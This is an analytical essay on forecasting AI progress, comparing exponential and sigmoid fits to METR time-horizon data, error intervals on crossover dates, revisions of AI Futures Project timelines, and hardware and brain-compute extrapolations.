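Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, told readers of the report that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to Mother Jones. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review of the reactions to the report, warns that small differences in acceleration can greatly change when things happen. It considers fully automated AI research in 2027 less than 50% likely, and disagrees with the AI Futures Project here.

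### The case for a sigmoid

The opposite view is that progress is already approaching a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used METR's horizons for 15 models that were state of the art at release, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

They began by fitting a single sigmoid to the horizons, minimizing the squared errors in minutes. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. They don't give a ceiling, but under their formula it is twice the horizon at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of 137 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much more than four and a half hours.

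They also built a model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" stands for what a language model can do without reasoning, and "reasoning" is the gain from training it to work through a problem step by step. That training started with o1 in September 2024, and the gain is zero for models without it. Each component follows its own sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as the base was slowing down, which made overall progress look like a single exponential.

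Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially until the first inflection point. Growth then slows as each sigmoid levels off, and stops after the last one does. Extrapolating an exponential therefore assumes that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep coming. Their forecast, which runs to January 2029, stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

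Their evidence for the shape is the fit to past data:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, sigmoid | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, flexible (spline) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

This comparison favors the single sigmoid because it has three parameters instead of two, and because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimizing the same error that the table reports, whereas METR minimizes errors in the logarithm. The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. With γ₂ close to zero, the two-component exponential becomes an ordinary exponential, so it could have matched METR's curve, but its error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the success rates on individual tasks instead.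 They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that all the errors are measured on data used in the fit. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and did not claim a rigorous forecast of their own.

Later measurements soon exceeded the single sigmoid's ceiling. METR had already published a horizon above it in December 2025, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the paper's list of models stops five days before that model's release. That measurement alone was weak evidence, because its 95% interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

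The two-component model did better, but only briefly. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, a doubling time of seven months gives just under seven hours in early July 2026. By then, reasoning would have been about halfway to its limit and the base probably close to its own, so the horizon could roughly double once more, to about 14 hours. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours. METR's original seven-month exponential was also much too slow, giving only about eight hours for that date.

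### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

METR's own objection to a sigmoid is that its left side looks like an exponential. Small differences in the data can therefore produce wildly different ceilings. The formula shows how small the differences are. If E is the value that the early exponential would have reached by a given date, the sigmoid is at

h = E / (1 + E/L)

When the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the sigmoid is only 9% below it. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so a ceiling ten times the current horizon would not be visible in the chart.

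By the same formula, reaching level H under a ceiling L takes log2(1/(1 − H/L)) doubling times longer than on the exponential. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay is about two weeks if the ceiling is ten times H, 3.6 months if it is twice H, and about a year if it is 10% above H. If the ceiling is at or below H, the curve never reaches H. A forecaster who expects a sigmoid therefore has to argue for a particular ceiling, because knowing only that growth must stop somewhere barely changes the date.

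Scott Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that although every exponential eventually levels off, forecasters tend to expect this right after the last data point. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilize, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar power was about to stop growing. He puts the paper by Ge and colleagues first on his list of such mistakes.

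He chose his examples because the predictions were wrong, so they don't show how often such predictions fail. One of his examples, the airspeed record, fits the two-component model well. The record rose through several generations of engines, each of which levelled off before a better one replaced it. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

Alexander thinks that the best way to predict a bend is to understand the process. Epidemiologists can estimate when an epidemic will slow down because they know how fast it spreads and how many people are still susceptible. For AI, forecasters can estimate the growth of data centers, but not how long researchers will keep finding new methods. For someone who knows nothing about the process, he recommends Lindy's law, by which a trend will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already.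 In the version that matches his numbers, a trend that has lasted a years continues for at least s more with probability

a / (a + s)

Alexander counts seven years since 2019, so the chance that the trend ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. For the exponential from GPT-6 Astra, the same rule gives a 92% chance that the trend lasts until the one-month date in April 2027 and a 65% chance that it lasts until the 125-year date in June 2030.

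But Alexander also says a trend's age should be counted from its last change. If the kink around o1 counts as a change, the current trend was only about two years old when Astra came out, and the two probabilities drop to 76% and 35%. The rule also doesn't distinguish between upward and downward bends in a trend. It is a reasonable default for the next few doublings, but for a level 12 doublings away, the result depends mostly on when the forecaster thinks the trend began.

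### A finite date that has passed

World population is a case in which a faster-than-exponential curve fitted centuries of data and then failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal Science. They fitted about two dozen estimates of world population, covering roughly two thousand years, with the curve

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

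where t is the calendar year. The curve becomes infinite in the middle of November 2026, and they gave an error of about five and a half years on that date. In terms of the earlier formula, d is about 50%, so each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before.

The date has now passed, and there are about 8.3 billion people. The table compares the curve with approximate United Nations estimates.

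| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

The growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, and in the 1970s it fell below the rate the curve required. But the population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s. Someone who checked only the number of people in 1990 would have concluded that the forecast was slightly too cautious, though growth had already been below the required rate for over a decade.

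The curve requires the growth rate to rise in proportion to the population. The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why this might have held for so long. More people produced more inventions, inventions allowed the land to feed more people, and for most of history the population grew to the limit of its food supply. But as people became richer and their children became more likely to survive, they chose to have fewer, so continued inventions no longer led to proportionally more births. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and have a little over two now.

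AI progress could depart from a finite-date curve in the same way if better models stopped shortening the time to the next ones, perhaps because chips, electricity or the time experiments take became the limit. As with population, the change would appear in the growth rate before it appeared in the level. If the doubling time is 3.6 months in September 2026, a year later it would be 2.4 months with a d of 10%, 3.0 months with a d of 5%, and still 3.6 months on an exponential. Horizons in September 2027 would be about 580, 470 and 400 hours respectively. METR's usual error bars are far too wide to distinguish these curves from one model's result, so a forecaster would need several models, measured on the same tasks, to find out whether the doubling time is still falling.

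## Choosing the data and putting an error interval on the date

Two forecasters who fit an exponential to METR's time horizons can get dates a year and a half apart for when the horizon reaches a working month, because they choose different fitting windows. Changing the window usually changes the slope, so the effect on the date grows with the distance to the human reference level.

### Doubling times by fitting window

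The table lists METR's doubling times for five windows. To make the dates comparable, every extrapolation starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

| Fitting window | Doubling time (95% interval) | Working month (167 hours) | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original paper | 207 days (166 to 240) | September 2028 | September 2034 |
| Since 2019, January 2026 revision | 196.5 days | July 2028 | March 2034 |
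| Since 2023, January 2026 revision | 131 days (107 to 161) | September 2027 | June 2031 |
| Since 2024, January 2026 revision | 89 days | February 2027 | August 2029 |
| November 2026 update, new tasks | about 3.6 months | May 2027 | July 2030 |

Starting the window in 2024 instead of 2019 brings the working-month date forward by almost 18 months and the 125-year date by more than four and a half years.

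The measurements behind a window can change too. METR's January 2026 revision shortened the doubling time in the two-point example from 172 to 151 days. About four fifths of that change comes from GPT-4, a 2023 model whose horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, which makes progress up to 2025 look faster.

METR also replaced the software that runs its tests. On identical tasks, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes. The doubling time between these two models is 113 days with the old software and 102 with the new. METR found no systematic difference across tasks, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software. A slope that depends on a few models can therefore move by about 10% for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

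The choice of benchmark had a larger effect in the 2025 paper. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with estimated repair times. Five doublings take nearly two years at the first rate and less than one at the second. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the repair-time estimates were too short for the easiest bugs, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

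### A break in the trend or a convenient starting point

The argument for a shorter window is that progress changed pace, so older models are weak evidence of the current rate. The danger is that a forecaster will look at the chart first and start the window wherever the line becomes steep. Splitting the two-point example at GPT-4o and o3 shows how much this can matter. GPT-4o's horizon on the new tasks was about 5 minutes.

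| Period | Days | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 426 | 0.5 | over two years |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 338 | 4.6 | 74 days |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 222 | 1.4 | 158 days |

A line from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 has a doubling time of 151 days. If the line starts at GPT-4o instead, the doubling time is 93 days, close to METR's figure for the window since 2024. GPT-4o was the last model before a very large jump, so a window that starts there includes the whole jump but leaves out the slow year before it. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, growth was no faster than on the line from GPT-4.

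Statisticians require stronger evidence for a break in a trend when its date was chosen from the same data. A slope change of about two standard errors is significant at the 5% level if the forecaster names the date beforehand. For a simple case with a large sample, the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated in 1993 that the threshold rises to about three standard errors if a program searches the middle 70% of the data for the best date. Searching is even riskier with METR's series because it has few models.

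Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* includes a model with separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning systems, a split based on a known change in how developers train AI. Another model searches for a break in the trend, but the break is kept only if it improves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit with a penalty for each extra parameter. Epoch AI also tried smooth curves, such as a quadratic, but constrained them so that progress could not slow down. These curves can help estimate an acceleration, but they could not have revealed a slowdown.

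The best protection is to propose the break in the trend first and then test it on later models. Forecasters can now do this with the 2025 paper's suggestion that growth has been faster since 2024. That suggestion rested on only seven frontier models, though o3 was already significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006).

GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of about 40 hours, came out 283 days after Claude Opus 4.5. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 to that date gives 14 hours with the doubling time since 2019, 24 hours with the one since 2023, and 49 hours with the one since 2024. The shortest window comes closest, despite its convenient starting point. One model on a new set of tasks can't show which trend is right, but METR's update, with a doubling time of about 110 days, also supports a faster trend than the one since 2019. For a forecast from late 2026, I would treat the 196-day doubling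 time since 2019 as a slowdown scenario, and the 89-day one since 2024 as somewhat too fast.

### The variance of a crossover date

A regression gives an error interval as well as a date. Let t̄ be the average release date of the models in the window and ȳ the average logarithm of their horizons. The fitted line passes through this average point, so the crossover date is

t* = t̄ + (log H − ȳ) / b

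where H is the human reference level and b is the slope. Both ȳ and b contain errors. In ordinary least squares these two errors are uncorrelated, so their effects on the variance simply add up:

Var(t*) ≈ (s²/b²) × [1/n + (t* − t̄)²/S]

Here n is the number of models, and s is the typical vertical distance between a model and the line. S is the sum of the squared distances, in days, between the release dates and their average. The 1/n term is the uncertainty about the height of the line. The other term is the uncertainty about its slope, and it grows with the square of the distance from the average release date to the crossover date. For far-off dates, the standard error grows roughly in proportion to that distance.

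Take five models from METR's January table: GPT-4 (3.5 minutes), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60), o3 (121), GPT-5 (214) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320). The regression gives these values:

- The doubling time, 1/b, is 151 days.
- The models scatter around the line by s = 0.35 doublings, or about 27%. At 151 days per doubling, s/b is 53 days.
- The average release date is 10 January 2025, and S is 602,270 square days.
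- The line reaches 167 hours on 26 December 2027, which is 1,080 days after the average release date.

The standard error is then 53 × √(1/5 + 1,080²/602,270) ≈ 77 days. With only five models, s is uncertain, so a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors (245 days) each way instead of the usual 1.96. It runs from April 2027 to August 2028.

This symmetric interval is only an approximation, because the slope is in the denominator of the formula for t*. If the slope is 25% steeper than estimated, the wait shrinks by 20%. If it is 25% flatter, the wait grows by 33%. Fieller's method allows for this by finding every date at which the reference level lies inside the regression's confidence band. It gives June 2027 to October 2028, about seven months before the central date and ten months after it. The same method gives much wider intervals for more distant levels:

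| Human reference level | Crossover date | Standard error | 95% interval (Fieller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | February 2027 | 57 days | September 2026 to October 2027 |
| One month (167 hours) | December 2027 | 77 days | June 2027 to October 2028 |
| 125 years | May 2032 | 183 days | January 2031 to May 2034 |

The fitting window affects the width of the interval as well as its center. GPT-4, the only early model of the five, accounts for 74% of S. Without it, the doubling time drops to 120 days and the working-month date moves six months earlier, to June 2027. But the interval then runs from July 2026 to December 2036, because four models released within nine months provide very little information about the slope. With slightly more scatter, the data would be compatible with no growth, and the interval would have no upper end.

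A forecaster who prefers a short window because it is more relevant should also accept a wider interval. A compromise is to use all the data but give older models less weight, though the forecaster must still choose how quickly the weights decline instead of choosing a starting date.

The regression interval also leaves out errors that all the models share. Every model attempts the same tasks, so if METR picked easy ones, all horizons would be too long and the points could still lie close to a line. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. If all horizons were too long or too short by a factor of two, the date would move by 151 days.

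### METR's sensitivity analysis of 2025

Kwa and colleagues estimated the error in their own date by simulation. For each source of error, they changed the data at random 10,000 times, refitted the trend and recorded when it reached one month. They varied five things separately:

- which tasks are in the suite
- which of a model's attempts at each task count
- which models the trend includes
- how the fit weights similar tasks and how strongly it penalizes steep curves, in ten combinations
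- how long each task takes people, by multiplying every time by a random factor as variable as the testers' own times

The first three are bootstraps, which repeatedly resample the existing data with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. They show how much the date depends on which tasks, attempts or models METR happened to have.

The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The end of this range is mid-2031 in the paper's introduction but mid-2030 in its discussion, and only mid-2030 fits a width of two years. The interval is fairly narrow because the simulations almost never produced a doubling time much longer than eight months.

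Using only the 2024 to 2025 trend changed the forecast much more than this noise did. Half the probability then fell in 2027 or even late 2026, around two years before the central estimate. The authors had little confidence in that trend because it was based on few models, but it has been more accurate so far.

A forecast can also start from the newest model instead of extending the fitted line. With a doubling time of 207 days, starting at o3's 110 minutes gives late December 2028, about half a year before the central estimate, because o3 was nearly one doubling above the line. Extending the line assumes that this lead is noise and will disappear, while starting from o3 assumes that it is permanent. If growth has just accelerated, the newest model is probably the better starting point, but using it lets a single lucky result shift the whole forecast.

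The paper also says that most of its authors' uncertainty comes from factors this analysis leaves out, namely future changes to the trend and whether the tasks resemble real work. An 80% interval for the actual event should therefore be much wider than the 80% interval from the simulations.

### METR's note of March 2026

After correcting its regularization mistake, METR checked which other decisions affect the horizons of recent models. The table converts each effect into a delay in the crossover date, assuming that horizons double every 151 days, as in the example, and that every model's horizon changes by the same factor.

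| Change | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the regularization | Up to 20% shorter | Up to 1.6 months later |
| Other success curves | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 3.1 months later |
| Private tasks only (Claude Opus 4.6) | 40% shorter | 3.7 months later |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 15% shorter | 0.8 to 1.2 months later |
| Removing noise in human task times | About 30% shorter (0 to 60%) | 2.6 months later (0 to 6.6) |
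| A different selection of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | 5 months earlier or later |

The result for other success curves comes from a weakness of the logistic curve, which assumes that a capable model almost never fails very short tasks. Real models occasionally do, and these failures have a large effect on the fit. They flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. When METR refit the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though the change could only improve its results.

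METR tried about ten alternatives to its curve, including simple rolling averages and curves that allow more failures on easy tasks. These alternatives raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. Changing the curve might therefore move the 80% date up to five months earlier. It might also move the 50% date three months later.

METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same steepness β for every model gave the best predictions. The apparent fall in β between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore be mostly noise.

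A handful of tasks can change a model's horizon substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model could have seen those tasks in training. On the private tasks alone, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing five machine-learning research tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are genuine because the model is generally good at this kind of optimization work.

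Switching curves, removing the public tasks and removing the noise in task times would together delay the working-month date by about nine months, even if each had its full effect and none of the effects overlapped. Moving the start of the window from 2024 to 2019 delays it by almost 18 months. For the 125-year level, the first three changes would still add about nine months, but moving the window delays the date by more than four and a half years.

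But the other corrections, like the regularization fix, mostly affect recent models, so they also change the slope. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon were 35% shorter and GPT-4's were unchanged, the working-month date would be six months later, twice the delay in the table.

### Which models to include: the Anthropic study

A forecaster outside the AI companies can usually include only released models. Including unreleased ones can change the estimate, as it did in METR's investigation of Anthropic from August to October 2026. The lower estimate of the speed-up, 1.7, comes from the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR attributed its higher figure of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) to newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

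Suppose a human reference level was 24 months away at the old pace. It is 14.1 months away at 1.7 times that pace and 12.6 months away at 1.9 times, so including the unreleased models brings the date forward by six weeks. The 95% interval runs from 8.6 to 16 months, so the statistical error matters more here than the choice of models.

Unreleased models have no release date, so a forecaster who includes them might use the date on which their training ended. If older models keep their release dates, and models are usually released three months after training ends, a year's progress appears to take nine months, which overstates the current rate of progress by a third. The forecaster needs to use the same kind of date for every model.

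The ratio of 1.9 also depends on the earlier period. METR compared the recent rate with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate were 20% higher than the earlier rate METR used, the ratio would drop to about 1.6. This would weaken the case for expecting still more acceleration, but it wouldn't change a date calculated from the current slope, because the recent measurements would stay the same.

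#### What caused the acceleration

METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the growth rate. On that estimate, Anthropic would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

Naam argues that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with its competitors. A company that is behind can copy known methods, and its progress may slow once it reaches the frontier. If so, one company's trend is a poor guide to the trend in the best AI from any company. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raises a similar concern about revenue. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, partly because the company is taking market share from OpenAI, and it may not keep up that rate once it has most of the market.

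Model size is another possible cause. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos, argues that a much larger model gives a one-time gain, and notes that Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's smaller Opus line, stayed on the old linear trend. If size did cause the gain, a window that ends with Mythos mixes progress over time with a change in size, and a forecaster should fit each size separately. But the commenter concedes that Opus 4.7 might have been trained on Mythos's outputs, in which case the Opus line stayed on trend because of Mythos.

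The unreleased models are evidence against a single jump, but they don't rule out catching up or higher spending. METR excluded only faster growth in training compute, so spending on staff, data and smaller experiments could still have contributed. The explanations could all be partly right.

The cause of the faster pace matters most for distant reference levels. A level that was five years away at the old pace would take 32 months to reach if progress stays 1.9 times as fast, but 49 months if progress returns to the old pace after one more year.

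Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from deciding between these cases. Sam McCandlish defended them in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

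### How published dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times since *AI 2027*, sometimes earlier and sometimes later. These revisions are easy to misread because the milestone and the model changed along with the evidence.

| Published | Milestone | Date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI passes human level | Mid-2027, in a scenario | – |
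| December 2025 | AI fully automates coding | 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model | Largely a changed assumption |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | New evidence and analysis |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | New evidence and a revised model |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Eli Lifland's median moves from about 2030 to 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

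The first date came from a scenario of how events might unfold. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* has AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028, but its subtitle already adds "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Comparing the scenario's date with a later median forecast overstates how much the forecasters changed their minds.

The largest delay came from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor, in significant part because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. News coverage added to the confusion. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained that the coverage contained substantial errors. To reduce the confusion, they changed the model's website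 to show results with Kokotajlo's parameters by default instead of Lifland's. This would have changed the dates shown on the site even if neither forecaster had changed his mind.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved almost a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Part of such a shift can come from lowering the required time horizon, as with the cut from three years to one, rather than from new data.

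The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly, although its authors thought their model and evidence had improved. Better modeling can make forecasters more confident in a date without moving it much, as it did here.

METR's report then caused a large revision in November. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, all the project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Comparing that date with the mid-2028 date for an automated coder understates the change, because the researcher would take over AI research as a whole, which is more than a coder does.

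Much of this revision seems to reflect new data. In December 2025, the forecasters had lengthened their timelines partly because they expected a smaller speed-up from AI before full automation. New evidence then contradicted that expectation. METR estimated a speed-up about five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario, and Kokotajlo had given a probability of only about 4% to an acceleration like the one in the benchmark trends and other observations.

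On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system also moved later over part of the period. That question requires more than coding, including the robotic skill to assemble a model car, so its median date can move differently from METR's trend. A median date also moves later as time passes without the event. If a forecaster gives the next year a 10% chance and the event doesn't happen that year, the new median is the old 55th percentile, even if the forecaster has learned nothing else.

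The timing of a revision can also mislead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that, six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Forecasters who changed their dates only in November were reacting partly to evidence that was already public.

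## Comparing with hardware cost and transistor counts

METR's record of time horizons starts with GPT-2 in 2019, so no long-range forecast based on it has reached its target date. Forecasts based on computer hardware go back to the 1970s. Forecasters estimated the computing power of the human brain and extrapolated when computers would match it. Several of the dates they predicted have passed.

The log2(k) rule also applies to hardware, but hardware improves more slowly, so the same error shifts the date further. Setting the human reference level ten times too low makes the extrapolated date one year too early for a metric that doubles every 3.6 months, and more than eight years too early for one that doubles every 2.5 years.

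### What Moore's law counts

In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, state Moore's law as a doubling of the transistors on a chip, while *The real cost of sequencing* states it as a doubling of the transistors per square inch. These metrics differ because chips have also become larger.

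The table compares Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 from 1971, with a Pentium 4 from 2004 and NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip from 2022. For clock speed, it uses a 2024 Intel desktop processor instead of the H100, because AI chips run at lower speeds.

| Metric | Doubling time, 1971 to 2004 | Doubling time since 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2.0 years | 1.9 years |
| Transistors per square millimeter | 2.6 years | 2.8 years |
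| Clock speed | 2.7 years | 27 years |

Until 2004, a forecaster could have used any of these as a rough measure of progress in computing. Then clock speed almost stopped rising. Chips had been able to run faster without getting hotter because smaller transistors needed less voltage, a relationship known as Dennard scaling. It broke down around 2005 because transistors leaked too much current at still lower voltages. Manufacturers then used their extra transistors to build more processor cores instead of faster ones. In late 2004, the trend in clock speed pointed to 10 gigahertz by 2008, but the desktop processor in the table, which is 20 years newer than the Pentium 4, runs at 6.2 gigahertz.

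The cost of a transistor fell even faster than the number per chip rose. In Farmer and Lafond's 38-year record, the cost halved every 1.4 years. After about 2012 the decline slowed sharply, and by some industry estimates it stopped, although the number of transistors per chip kept growing. A forecaster who used "Moore's law" for both would have been right about transistor counts but would have overestimated the fall in cost.

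*The real cost of sequencing* explains long exponentials like these as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each innovation, much as Ge and colleagues do for AI. For clock speed, no new S-curve replaced the old one.

### Doubling times for price-performance

Forecasts of human-level AI mostly use price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year, a doubling time of 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3). Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, a doubling time of 12 years, and then price-performance roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A forecast made in mid-2024 from only the data since 2023 would have greatly underestimated the growth that followed.

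The rate looks steadier over a longer period. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016. That is 5.2 doublings in about nine years, or again one every 1.7 years.

Older estimates vary more. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists doubling times of 2.32 years for ordinary processors, 4.4 years from another study, and 1.08 years for "Huang's law", which describes speed rather than speed per dollar. At these rates, hardware would take 23, 44 and 11 years, respectively, to reach a human reference level a thousand times above today's.

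Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an operation. Chips can calculate with 64-bit numbers, which are very precise, or with 16-bit or even 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but much faster to process. AI works well with low precision, so designers have favored it. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, criticize Huang's law for comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones, which gives almost twice the growth rate they find. Their own trends for the best NVIDIA data-center chip of each year from 2007 to 2025 also differ widely:

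| Metric | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 1.3 years |
| 64-bit operations per second | 2.0 years |
| Memory size | 2.7 years |
| Price | 3.4 years |
| 16-bit operations per second per dollar | 2.2 years |
| Memory size per dollar | 12 years |

The 2.2-year figure follows from the growth rates of speed and price. Chip speed alone overstates progress for a buyer with a fixed budget, because the best chips have become much more expensive. If memory is the bottleneck for human-level AI, a forecast based on operations per dollar will be decades too early.

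Purchase price isn't the full cost either. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that its figures exclude electricity, cooling and buildings, and that better software often makes the same hardware much faster, a gain no hardware trend includes.

### Counting transistors, neurons and synapses

People often compare the number of transistors on a chip with the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain. Chips have already passed that number, but the year they did so depends on what counts as one chip. In August 2019, Cerebras announced a processor made from an entire silicon wafer, with 1.2 trillion transistors. Among more conventional processors, Apple's M1 Ultra passed 86 billion in March 2022, with 114 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon joined together. NVIDIA's H100, announced the same month, fell just short, with 80 billion on one piece.

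The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Counting synapses instead of neurons raises the human reference level about 1,200-fold. That is 10.2 doublings, or 20 years at Moore's two-year pace. NVIDIA's B200, announced in March 2024, has 208 billion transistors. It is 8.9 doublings short of one transistor per synapse, so the crossover date is early 2042. If the brain has 10^15 synapses, another common estimate, the date is late 2048.

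A synapse may also need more than one transistor. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) assumes that each synapse stores about one byte. A byte has eight bits, and ordinary computer memory uses one transistor per bit, so the required number of transistors doubles three times. At one doubling every two years, this moves the extrapolated date six years later.

AI developers can, however, use more than one chip. About 480 B200s have as many transistors as the brain has synapses, and large AI data centers use tens of thousands of chips. The same comparison therefore gives a date of 2019 if the unit is a wafer, a date in the 2040s if it is a chip, and a date already past, even for synapses, if it is a data center. None of these dates is much evidence about intelligence, because a transistor is a simple switch. It does less than a neuron at any one moment but switches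 about a million times faster.

Neurons in artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI models, seem a closer match. In their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville wrote that these networks had doubled in size roughly every 2.4 years. They concluded that without faster growth, networks would not match the human brain's neuron count until at least the 2050s.

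OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was close to this trend. Its 96 layers each have 49,152 hidden neurons, or 4.7 million in total. Reaching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 14.2 more doublings, which gives a date of 2054. But GPT-3 also has 175 billion adjustable connections, and matching the brain's synapses would take only 9.2 doublings, which gives 2042. Even a network with a hundred times as many neurons as GPT-3 would have less than 1% of the brain's number. If AI can already do software tasks that take people a working week, the number of neurons was a poor guide to when it would be able to do them.

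### Estimating the brain's computing power

Forecasters can avoid matching parts one to one by estimating how many operations per second a computer needs to do what the brain does. Moravec, a roboticist, started from the retina because its function was well understood. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1 million × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

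Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since a different fraction would support a different estimate.

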